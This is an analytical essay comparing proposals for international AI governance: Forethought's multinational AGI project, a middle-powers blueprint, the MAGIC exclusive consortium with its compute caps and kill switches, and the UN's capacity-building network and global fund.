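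The allies may have less influence than MacAskill intends. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought all of the last 23%, and the project counted only governments' shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds mark by itself. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree would still protect the allies, but the draft treaty omits it, and anyone who takes up the plan should restore it.

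MacAskill takes the basic structure from Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Rose Hadshar and MacAskill describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Congress committed the United States to a global system in August 1962. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited region.

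The United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, because the founders based votes on expected use, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

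The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreements were temporary. Permanent ones took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill borrows the idea of a temporary agreement, and his treaty would call for a new arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in the 1960s people expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country that controlled AGI might pull further ahead and would then have little reason to give up votes. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that a growing American lead would make such a trade less attractive to Washington.

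Intelsat's rules on sharing technology would suit an AI project poorly. Its members got free access to all its inventions and technical data, which was fairly safe because few of them could launch a satellite. With AI, the technical data and the weights are most of what a rival needs. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* in an online forum thought it would be hard or impossible to stop the technology spreading from a multinational project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest giving a small core of members full technical access and the others much less, but otherwise leave the problem to future work.

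MacAskill's later plan has a more detailed answer. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the nine founders, so that any six could unlock them together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The key is a secret number *k*, and a computer hides it in a random curve:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the key. Five points reveal nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through them. So the United States and four allies could not unlock the weights without a sixth founder.

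This protects the weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt a model to run it. Whoever controls the data centre might copy the model then, and half of the project's computing would be in the United States. MacAskill therefore wants kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. He suspects that the United States might refuse, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

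The treaty also says that a model counts as safe only if it can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as making a new biological weapon. It does not explain how to screen customers or what to do about a model that fails only occasionally. It also gives individual researchers no right of entry. The project would hire companies to do the development, so a scientist would presumably have to work for one of them to get in.

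Non-member countries would be in good standing if they could show that they had trained no model above the limit without permission and had not attacked a member. They would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10% of equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every non-member country qualified, Nigeria, with roughly 3% of their combined population, would receive about 0.2% of the total equity. Countries that lost good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

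The treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership, which could hurt even well-behaved non-members. It gives Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as an example of such a chip, so a university in a non-member country might be unable to buy even fairly old chips for a specialised vaccine model and could only rent a general model from the project.

### The Blueprint for middle powers

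MacAskill published these ideas as work in progress and has since become more hesitant about them. Even if the plan is sound, it would do little for a government that mainly wants to depend less on the United States. Belfield considers a joint project without the United States, but calls it very much a second-best option that allies could use as a bargaining threat. Abecassis and colleagues make such a project their first choice.

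The Blueprint doesn't list member countries. Most of its examples are European, but its 29 authors also include people from Canadian and South Korean institutions and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government. Admission appears to depend mainly on the talent, data and computing power a country can contribute. The Blueprint appeals to democratic values throughout but does not say whether a capable autocracy could join.

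The middle powers would have three resources to pool:

- **Compute:** Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. At the time of the Blueprint, the known clusters of the G7 countries other than the United States had the power of about 79,000 H100s, against 1,079,000 in the United States.
- **Talent:** of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This includes people who left long ago for American companies, so it mostly shows how many the project could try to attract back.
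- **Data:** members could share specialised public datasets and the cost of expert labelling, in which specialists mark or correct examples for a model to learn from.

The project would have a few main sites, too few for every member to host one, and would run some work across national computing centres. Abecassis and colleagues want it to bet on new methods and reliability rather than try to match American spending. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to pay for models they can trust and control. Nearly all the chips would still come from American companies, so the project would reduce its members' dependence on the United States without ending it.

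The founders would decide how members use the finished models. Abecassis and colleagues mention licences, a central service, open release or a mixture, and assume licensing for illustration. Each member's access could scale with its contribution of money, chips, data or people. Countries with less to offer might join as research partners, though it isn't clear what they would be allowed to use. Researchers would get competitive salaries, large computing resources and the chance to work on AI outside a private company. The Blueprint has no procedure for vetting them.

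It also says very little about misuse by customers. It focuses mainly on the risks of relying on foreign suppliers, though it recommends the strongest security for the largest projects. It also argues that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder to withhold a technology from everyone else, and counts this as an advantage because it should help the benefits spread. But it might also be harder for the group to withhold a model that helps people build weapons, especially if one member had been promising it to its own industry.

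The general idea has gained support since. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise this cooperation. EFAI puts part of the idea into practice, though so far only among EU countries. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more sceptical in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence.

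### The countries left out

All four projects would begin without most of the world. The nine founding members in Forethought's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. MacAskill concedes that this is unjust, but argues that the project needs the United States, which would probably refuse to join if it had less power, and that the likely alternative is one country deciding everything.

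In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), Hadshar and MacAskill fear that the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to rule the world in practice, so they care most about avoiding a dictator. On this view, most of the gain comes from having a coalition at all. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding a coalition of several hundred million to all of humanity multiplies it by only about ten.

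That conclusion depends on counting in multiples. By headcount, the founding group brings in about 750 million people, and extending it to everyone would add more than seven billion. Counting in multiples makes some sense if the aim is a variety of views on the board, but it is a poor measure of fairness to the people who have no vote.

They also argue that a wider membership could make authoritarian control more likely. In polling across 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by a strongman or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. This is a reason for caution about giving votes to authoritarian governments, but it does not justify excluding democracies such as Brazil and India from the founding group. Those democracies are missing because they have less bargaining power.

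Sharing the benefits with outsiders is a better reply. Brundage argues that everyone deserves a share because advanced AI puts everyone at risk, and Forethought's treaty would apply this principle through equity and access. But the members would vote on which countries were in good standing, so an outsider could lose its AI services and trade through a decision in which it had no say. Independent arbitration would make the promise to share benefits more credible.

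Belfield expects poorer countries to do better if they have something to trade. Their people's writing and images help train the models, and criminals in a neglected country who misuse AI can harm rich countries too. He leaves open how much bargaining power this gives them.

Countries outside the coalition may also turn to China. In July 2026 China launched a global AI organisation with Russia and 28 other countries, according to China Economic Review's *An AI alliance* (2026). The organisation mainly aims to lead in setting AI standards, so it does not replace a shared laboratory, but it could help China win customers. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that many governments are trying to use both American and Chinese technology, and that experts think their freedom to do so may be shrinking. If the coalition offers these countries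 access only after it has built AGI, they may already have committed themselves to China.

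## One exclusive consortium for all advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one international laboratory develop all advanced AI. To eliminate the rivals that a coalition project would face, the laboratory's member countries would ban everyone else from trying. The paper rejects the usual plan of letting companies build a system and testing it afterwards, because a system might become dangerous while it is still in training. It argues that governments should regulate advanced AI as they do biological weapons, without waiting for someone to build a dangerous one first.

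### The four requirements

- **Exclusive:** only MAGIC may train a model with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members make cloud companies block larger training runs, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stay out or break the rules.
- **Safety-focused:** MAGIC starts with models about as capable as GPT-4 and tries to build equally capable ones whose safety it can prove. If it succeeds, it slowly moves on to stronger models. If not, it stops and waits for a breakthrough.
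- **Highly secure:** the machines have no internet connection. Staff accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, face prison if they leak secrets, and may not do similar work after they leave. The authors suggest Singapore as a site, partly because it gets on with both the United States and China.
- **Collectively supported:** countries found MAGIC by treaty, perhaps on American and Chinese initiative, and share the benefits among all signatories.

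Narrow AI, such as a system that reads medical scans or detects fraud, would continue as before. Hausenloy and colleagues consider such systems controllable because people supervise what they do. But the legal limit depends on how much computing the training took, not on the model's purpose, so a huge model of proteins could exceed it while a small general-purpose model would stay legal. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a lower limit, above which developers would have to report their training runs and accept audits. They give no figure for it, but Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, put it at 10²¹ operations.

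### The case for a monopoly

If the main danger lies in building a system that nobody knows how to control, even careful rules about who may use it would help little, since it could harm people who had never used it. Competition makes this danger worse because companies with close rivals can't easily slow down. They may also connect a model to the internet, which makes it easier to sell but harder to contain. A sole developer could be cautious without losing market share.

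A monopoly would also end private misuse of the most capable models, because no company could sell one to a customer who would misuse it or post its weights online. Joint control would give a say to countries that now have none. MacAskill sees some of the same advantages in Forethought's plan for an international project. He thinks even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable.

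However, a monopoly would only provide more time to make AI safe. If MAGIC trained a system it could not control, shared ownership would not make that system safer. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would not attempt stronger models until it had made existing ones safe. That answer is good if the governments funding the laboratory are willing to wait, perhaps for many years. Miotti (2023) concedes in *Taking control* that experts do not yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe.

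### What members and outsiders would get

At first, MAGIC would make countries equal mainly by keeping advanced AI from all of them. The paper is much vaguer about access than about security:

| Question | What the paper proposes | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Any country | Fees, votes and expulsion |
| Who may work there? | Experts who pass security checks, from as many countries as possible | Who selects them, and whether every member gets a place |
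| What do signatories receive? | Scientific results, and later an "equitable" share of the economic gains | How to calculate the shares |
| May outside researchers query the models? | No such service, though MAGIC might offer remote computing time | Whether members would eventually get a service or the weights |
| Who approves a release? | A safety check must come first | Who carries it out, and to what standard |

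MAGIC's first benefits would come from building narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and using them to look for discoveries such as a cure for cancer. It could share each discovery with every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose AI that did much of the world's paid work would be harder to share. "Equitable" could mean equal shares for each country, for each person or for each dollar contributed, and countries with populations as different as India's and Luxembourg's would probably disagree about which to use.

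Joining the consortium would not necessarily get a country's scientists into its laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that openness conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries take part in the ban on training large models but only a few in the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up the right to train large models without having anyone inside the laboratory to see what it was getting in return.

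A university designing a vaccine could still train a specialised model below the limit. In some versions of the plan, it could also use a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that MAGIC would lend remotely while monitoring its use. But the paper offers the university no way to query MAGIC's best models itself, so it would depend on MAGIC choosing to work on its virus.

Even published research would reach the university slowly. A technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model might make AI easier to understand, but someone outside could use it to make the largest existing models far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, including with scientists from member countries. "Taking control" leaves the decision to build more powerful systems to "MAGIC researchers and world leaders", but does not specify what happens if the two groups disagree.

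### From a joint laboratory to a ban

The same consortium design has appeared under two names. Miotti called it the "Multilateral AGI Consortium" in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, a magazine article published before the MAGIC paper. The paper and "Taking control" both use "Multinational" instead.

"Taking control" expands MAGIC's powers to include setting the limits on computing, certifying national regulators and maintaining a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. Governments would practise it in regular drills. Countries that joined would get technical expertise, and those that refused would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions.

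Miotti's draft treaty, by contrast, does not mention MAGIC. Governments would only promise to negotiate an agency that would study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. One sentence of the treaty commits the parties to cooperate on sharing the benefits. The treaty is stricter than the MAGIC paper because it bans the use of models above the limit as well as their training. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 was about twenty times over the limit, so its users would have lost a product already on sale.

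ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, later published *A Narrow Path*. The plan would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the ban stable while scientists learned to build powerful AI that people could control. The plan includes a joint body called GUARD. One reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry. Subscriptions would give outsiders access to GUARD's models, but relying on that income would also tempt GUARD to release them early.

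By 2026 the group was campaigning for the ban itself. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, define its goal as an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) calls for the same ban and doesn't mention a joint laboratory. This is consistent with his belief that nobody is close to a technical solution, since without one a laboratory licensed to build superintelligence would itself be dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. If these authors are right about the risk of extinction, the ban would be worth far more than any scheme for sharing access, but a government that doubts them would give something up for little in return.

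### Keeping the limit low enough

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a limit meant to block the same capabilities after *t* years must fall to

L(t) = 10²⁴ / gᵗ

If efficiency doubles every year, the limit has to fall to 10²¹ operations within ten years. If it triples, the limit has to fall that far in a little over six. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to lower the limit over time, and Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year. But a limit that keeps falling will eventually apply to some of the narrow systems that MAGIC was supposed to exempt.

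A low limit is also hard to enforce. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so a thousand chips running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The chips would cost $34 million, at $34,000 each. In his 2026 essay, Miotti argues that satellites can track the data centres behind powerful AI because they use as much electricity as small cities. That is true of the largest clusters, but a thousand chips would fit in an ordinary industrial building, and smugglers have already brought far more than a thousand into China.

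Hausenloy and colleagues think members could enforce the limit at home without new monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. However, some of those companies, such as Google, also train frontier models, so they would be policing themselves. A more basic flaw is that the draft treaty counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, while developers now do most of their training with shorter ones. A company could therefore argue that a frontier training run barely counted towards the limit.

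Most of these problems have remedies, such as a better definition and outside inspectors. Rising efficiency is the hardest to deal with. Miotti himself warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so little computing power that nobody could monitor its development. If so, a limit on computing power could fail long before the 20 years that "A Narrow Path" aims for are up.

### Whether governments would agree

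The MAGIC paper sets political feasibility aside, though it suggests that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. "Taking control" was more optimistic and imagined that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In June 2026 Miotti was still calling for a treaty, but he admitted that the US government had little interest in international cooperation.

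Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, whereas MAGIC would ask companies to give up their best products before it had a safe replacement. They also cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large project can keep its secrets, but this overlooks Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

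The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent. As *Harnessing AI Risk* recounts, the United States proposed soon after the Second World War that a single UN agency take over all nuclear weapons and research. The Soviet Union refused, and an arms race followed. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* accepts that a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would make AI safer, but considers that combination unrealistic and argues that an international inspectorate would be far easier to create.

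Miotti replies that nuclear non-proliferation once looked just as unlikely. He also argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. That second argument should persuade any government that expects to lose control of superintelligence, but not one that expects to control it and use it against its rivals. Public opinion may help a little. In a 2023 poll that ControlAI commissioned, 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, though a watchdog is a much more modest proposal than a monopoly developer.

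ControlAI estimates that with $50 million a year it would have about a 10% chance of getting artificial superintelligence (ASI) banned. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* pointed out that, according to a footnote, the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". MAGIC would also need governments to agree on a joint laboratory, which the estimate doesn't cover.

### Who would restrain the consortium

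If one body held all the world's advanced AI, whoever controlled that body might have unmatched power. MAGIC's safeguards mostly target thieves and careless or disloyal staff, and would do little to stop a group of member governments from using the models to dominate everyone else. Secrecy could protect the abusers, since a scientist who exposed them might go to prison. Miotti's draft treaty protects whistleblowers, but they would have to report to their own government or to a trusted international agency, which might be the body they were complaining about.

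"Taking control" would also give MAGIC a conflict of interest, because MAGIC would set the limit for its potential competitors and strengthen its own monopoly each time it lowered that limit. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests dividing these powers. A joint laboratory would do the research, a council would make the political decisions, and a separate agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A scientific commission would advise them, and another body would settle disputes. MAGIC's supporters should adopt a similar division of powers, whatever they decide about the rest.

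Separate institutions might still be powerless if the host country sent soldiers into the data centre. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, which builds on MAGIC, therefore proposes letting individual states monitor a central organisation and intervene if its AI exceeds agreed limits. But a government that could halt the project could also threaten to do so during an unrelated dispute.

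A few unelected companies already hold a great deal of this power, as MAGIC's supporters can fairly point out, but those companies compete with one another and governments can regulate them. MacAskill favours a monopoly but lists abuse of power and slower innovation among its disadvantages compared with regulated private development. He also warns that a UN-run global project could stall in the Security Council and make more concessions to authoritarian countries. MAGIC would probably face similar problems if it included both the United States and China.

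*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors around the world. This would be much easier to set up than MAGIC and would spread the profits beyond the companies' home countries. But poor countries could not afford many shares, and dividends would not give their universities access to the models.

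## The UN's capacity network and global fund

Many of the countries left out of the coalition projects have little prospect of training a frontier model, even if they are invited to join one. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body proposed helping them through a capacity development network and a global fund for AI, a more modest plan than a shared laboratory. The network would link centres that lend out computing power, data and teachers, and the fund would help pay for them. The Advisory Body's members served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations did not commit any government to contribute.

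### A floor under the AI divide

The Advisory Body wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by ensuring that countries in every region had enough skilled people, chips and data to work out what AI could do for their development, adapt models to local needs and take part in international projects. A country that reached this floor might still be unable to train anything close to a frontier model. The Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries computing power that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire".

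Many countries are well below even that floor. In 2024 only one African country had a computing cluster among the world's 300 largest. One company in the global South spent $70 million on a three-month training run with rented chips, and the Advisory Body says that owning the chips would have cost many times less. Data are unevenly spread too. About half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, so a model trained on them may have little information about patients in West Africa.

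A survey for the Advisory Body supports its emphasis on these basics. In August 2024, about 70 experts rated 13 obstacles to using AI in poorer countries on a scale from 1 to 5. Weak infrastructure came first, at 4.46, just ahead of a lack of compute. Lack of access to existing models came eighth, at 3.93. The ranking might be different now that developers and governments hold back some of the best models.

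### Sharing chips through a network of centres

The Advisory Body wanted at least one or two main centres, which it called nodes, in each region of the world. Some would host clusters of chips, and others might lead on training or testing. Universities and companies could join through the nearest node. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would connect the centres and help arrange for researchers at one centre to use another's chips.

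The network would mainly serve researchers and social entrepreneurs who want to use AI for a local public purpose. A team in a country with few chips could get time on a cluster elsewhere to train a model or fine-tune an existing one, then test it in a sandbox, a contained setting where mistakes do little harm. Public officials would learn how to govern AI, students could take online courses, and promising people could spend time at a university or technology company on a fellowship. Some of those companies will probably hire their fellows, and the experts in the survey considered keeping trained people almost as hard as training them.

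Time-sharing makes sense because a research team often needs many chips for a short period. Suppose ten universities each need 400 chips for five weeks a year. Buying their own at $34,000 a chip would cost them $136 million in total, and the 4,000 chips would sit idle for nine-tenths of the year. Taking turns on a single set of 400 would cost $13.6 million. The real saving would be smaller, because several teams would want the chips at once and some could not legally send patient records to another country.

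The Advisory Body also hoped to use existing supercomputers when they would otherwise be idle. But it noted that different kinds of hardware don't work together easily, and that some machines run urgent jobs, such as weather forecasts, that can't wait for a visiting researcher's work to finish.

The Advisory Body called this idea a "distributed-CERN". CERN brings scientists from many countries to one set of machines, whereas the network would spread out the machines as well. That would suit hundreds of small projects but be a poor way to train one very large model. This was acceptable to the Advisory Body, which wanted the network to encourage national and regional centres rather than concentrate hardware and talent itself.

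### What the fund would pay for

The fund would collect money from public and private donors, along with gifts in kind. A company might offer computing time, models, data or training courses below the market price, for example. The fund would pass some of this on through the network. The Advisory Body thought that even a fairly modest fund could pay for:

- a shared cluster for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language;
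- a sandbox where developers could fine-tune open models with good local data;
- high-quality data sets in fields where no company expects a profit;
- research on new uses of AI and on ways to link different computers.

Users would take turns on the equipment and pay "reasonable usage fees" towards its upkeep. A fee discourages people from booking time they don't need, but it could also exclude the universities that most need help. The Advisory Body did not suggest an amount or an exemption for the poorest users.

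The fund's board would include people from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies, and scientists would advise it. The Advisory Body asked for independent oversight but did not say how votes would be divided or what should happen when a board member's company wanted to sell services to the fund.

The Advisory Body named CERN, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as precedents. The two health funds are probably the closer match, since they collect money mainly from richer donors to spend in poorer countries. However, a chip needs electricity and engineers every day and soon has to be replaced, whereas a vaccine needs little further support once given. The Advisory Body recognised that reliable power and internet connections had to come first, but its list of purchases for the fund does not include them.

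### Who would qualify

Any country could in principle take part in the network and fund, whatever its political system. They are therefore far more open than Belfield's alliance of democracies or the European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues designed. The main test is need, as the fund's shared computing would serve developers from countries that have neither adequate capacity nor the means to buy it.

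The Advisory Body did not define "adequate". If it meant enough to train a frontier model, nearly every country would qualify for support, so it presumably meant enough for small and medium-sized models. It also set no income limit and named no countries. Brazil, for instance, has capable universities with far less computing power than they could use, and a fund could reasonably include or exclude it.

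The rules for individual users are just as loose. A public university's effort to design a vaccine against a local disease would almost certainly count as a "local public interest" project, but it is unclear whether a start-up's work selling crop advice to large plantations would. The Advisory Body left the details of access to future "protocols", which would have to settle how teams apply, who ranks the applications and how much computing time each team gets.

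A public-interest test may also be hard to apply when the applicant is a government. A ministry could ask for chips to build a health model and later use what its staff had learned to monitor dissidents. The Advisory Body wanted the network to follow UN human rights commitments but proposed no procedure for suspending a member that broke them.

### Matching finance to a country's needs

Governments took up the fund cautiously. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options", under which no country would have to pay. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the request, which stressed money from companies and philanthropists.

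Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity, because countries that can repay a loan need different help from those that can't.

| Tier | What a country typically has | Finance that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable electricity and internet, very little expertise, usually no national AI strategy | Aid, philanthropy and the country's own revenue |
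| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government, and early pilot projects | Largely the same, since returns are still too low for most private investors |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or medium-sized clusters, and some start-ups | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI, advanced cloud services and a skilled workforce | A similar mix |
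| 4: AI developers | Large general-purpose models of its own and a lot of domestic compute | Mainly private shares and loans |

The tiers come closer to an eligibility rule than anything in the Advisory Body's report. The fund would start with countries in tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Guterres expected most of these countries to be among the least developed, landlocked or small island states, but he did not publish a list or a formula for assigning countries to tiers. Countries in the higher tiers would mainly get help finding donors and matching offers of equipment or training to their needs.

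With $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. It might close once it had met its goals. Each country would first acquire what Guterres called a minimum irreducible capacity, which consists of some skilled people, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and links with other countries. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national strategy.

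The target is low but realistic. A country that reached tier 1 would have some chips in a university and a few pilot projects in its schools or clinics. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classifies as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. Guterres proposed to help only some of them at first, which would allow larger grants but force the fund to choose among countries with similar needs.

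Other donors have announced much larger sums, including a $60 billion fund for Africa, but in several cases did not say where the money would come from. Most of the existing money is also tied to one country or region. Guterres calculated that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the programmes announced so far.

### Raising and spending the money

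The most ambitious proposal for raising money is a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of between 0.01% and 0.05% of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion at the lower rate would require $10 trillion of transactions. Guterres cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That averages roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years. Technology companies handle far more money than airlines do, but because the contributions would be voluntary, a company could stop making them whenever its profits fell.

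Bonds would provide money sooner. Governments would promise payments over 10 to 20 years, and a body such as the World Bank would sell bonds backed by those promises. Gavi nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way. Vaccines bought with borrowed money may protect a child for life, but donors could still be paying for a cluster of AI chips a decade after it became obsolete. Bonds would be better suited to buildings, power supplies and education.

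Another option is to cancel part of a country's debt if it invests an equivalent amount in AI. This would appeal to a government that owes more than it can easily repay. However, the government could not spend the savings on other needs, such as clinics, and if it was not going to repay the debt anyway, it would have to find new money for the investment. Guterres noted that these swaps would need safeguards against bad outcomes.

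He also suggested paying some grants only when a country met agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries, which design their own programmes. Results are harder to judge in AI than in health, where the number of patients treated is a fairly good measure of a programme. A government can, for example, publish a national AI strategy that nobody follows. The poorest countries also have the fewest staff to collect evidence of results, so the AI fund should probably give them most of their money in advance.

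Companies could give computing credits or training in return for access to new markets and skilled people. This is a cheap way to start, but a hospital that builds its records system on one company's free credits may find it expensive to leave when they run out. The fund could reduce this risk by preferring gifts that work with open models and let the hospital keep its data in a format other suppliers can use.

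A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, recipients' representatives and others would guide the fund's spending, and independent experts would assess each proposal. Contributions and decisions would be public, which should expose some conflicts of interest. Donors could still have the most influence because they could refuse to pay into the fund again.

### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

Guterres's report also invited governments to create AI centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the idea at the General Assembly in 2025, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that the network grew out of work by those two countries and a UNESCO-sponsored AI ethics centre in Riyadh.

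At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, the top of his earlier range. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that he wanted it to support skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries. According to UN India, he said the sum was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue.

The network has progressed faster than the fund. Its members launched it in Geneva on 5 July 2026 as the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped coordinate the launch and has already trained officials and researchers from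 poorer countries in AI ethics and security.

Unlike in the Advisory Body's plan, governments nominate the network's centres, so the number in each region depends partly on who volunteers. Germany's foreign ministry nominated the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), which studies the social effects of the internet. HIIG will train local experts to assess whether AI applications serve the public (HIIG, 2026), which is useful but does not provide more chips.

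According to HIIG, the network's members pool computing capacity, data sets, models and expertise. They were still working out how to govern the network when it began, so it is unclear how much computing power they have committed, or whether a researcher from outside a member institution can apply to use it.

On 6 and 7 July, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the Advisory Body had also recommended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes calls at the meeting for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Guterres made capacity one of his four priorities for the meeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He later said 111 of the countries taking part had never before joined an international discussion of AI. The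 next session is due in New York in May 2027.

Later in July, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, and that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. By 23 November, when a summit on AI safety was held in Bridgetown, Barbados, he had proposed a "Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). It is unclear how closely the fund's terms follow the 2025 options.

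The organisers of the Bridgetown summit expected it to produce pledges but no negotiated agreement, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported a proposal by participants for governments, businesses and philanthropists to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. The summit's final call urged the same three groups to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua does not mention any sum promised to the pools or the fund.

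The pools resemble the regional nodes of 2024, and they would use scarce chips better than small clusters in every country. Members would have to agree on a host, which would control the building and the electricity and could give its own universities priority. Splitting a pool between sites in two countries would make it less efficient, but the other members could use the second site if one host cut them off.

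Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to raise most of the money. A large American contribution looks doubtful while the White House opposes anything resembling "global governance" of AI, a position its science adviser restated in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Safety tests without checks on users

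The Advisory Body wanted risk assessment and safety testing to be part of the network's training from the start. The fund could also pay for what the body called a "governance stack", shared tools and procedures for testing security and safety. A small team that could not afford specialists could use these to check, for example, whether a farming model recommends dangerous amounts of pesticide.

These tests would check the model, not the person who built it. A reliable model would also be useful to a chemist who wanted to make a poison. Neither the Advisory Body's recommendations on the network and fund nor Guterres's financing report includes a rule for vetting users, a list of forbidden projects or a procedure for closing an account. A cluster's operator could add all of these, since it controls who gets time on the chips. But the proposed collection of shared models would be harder to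 control if users could download the weights.

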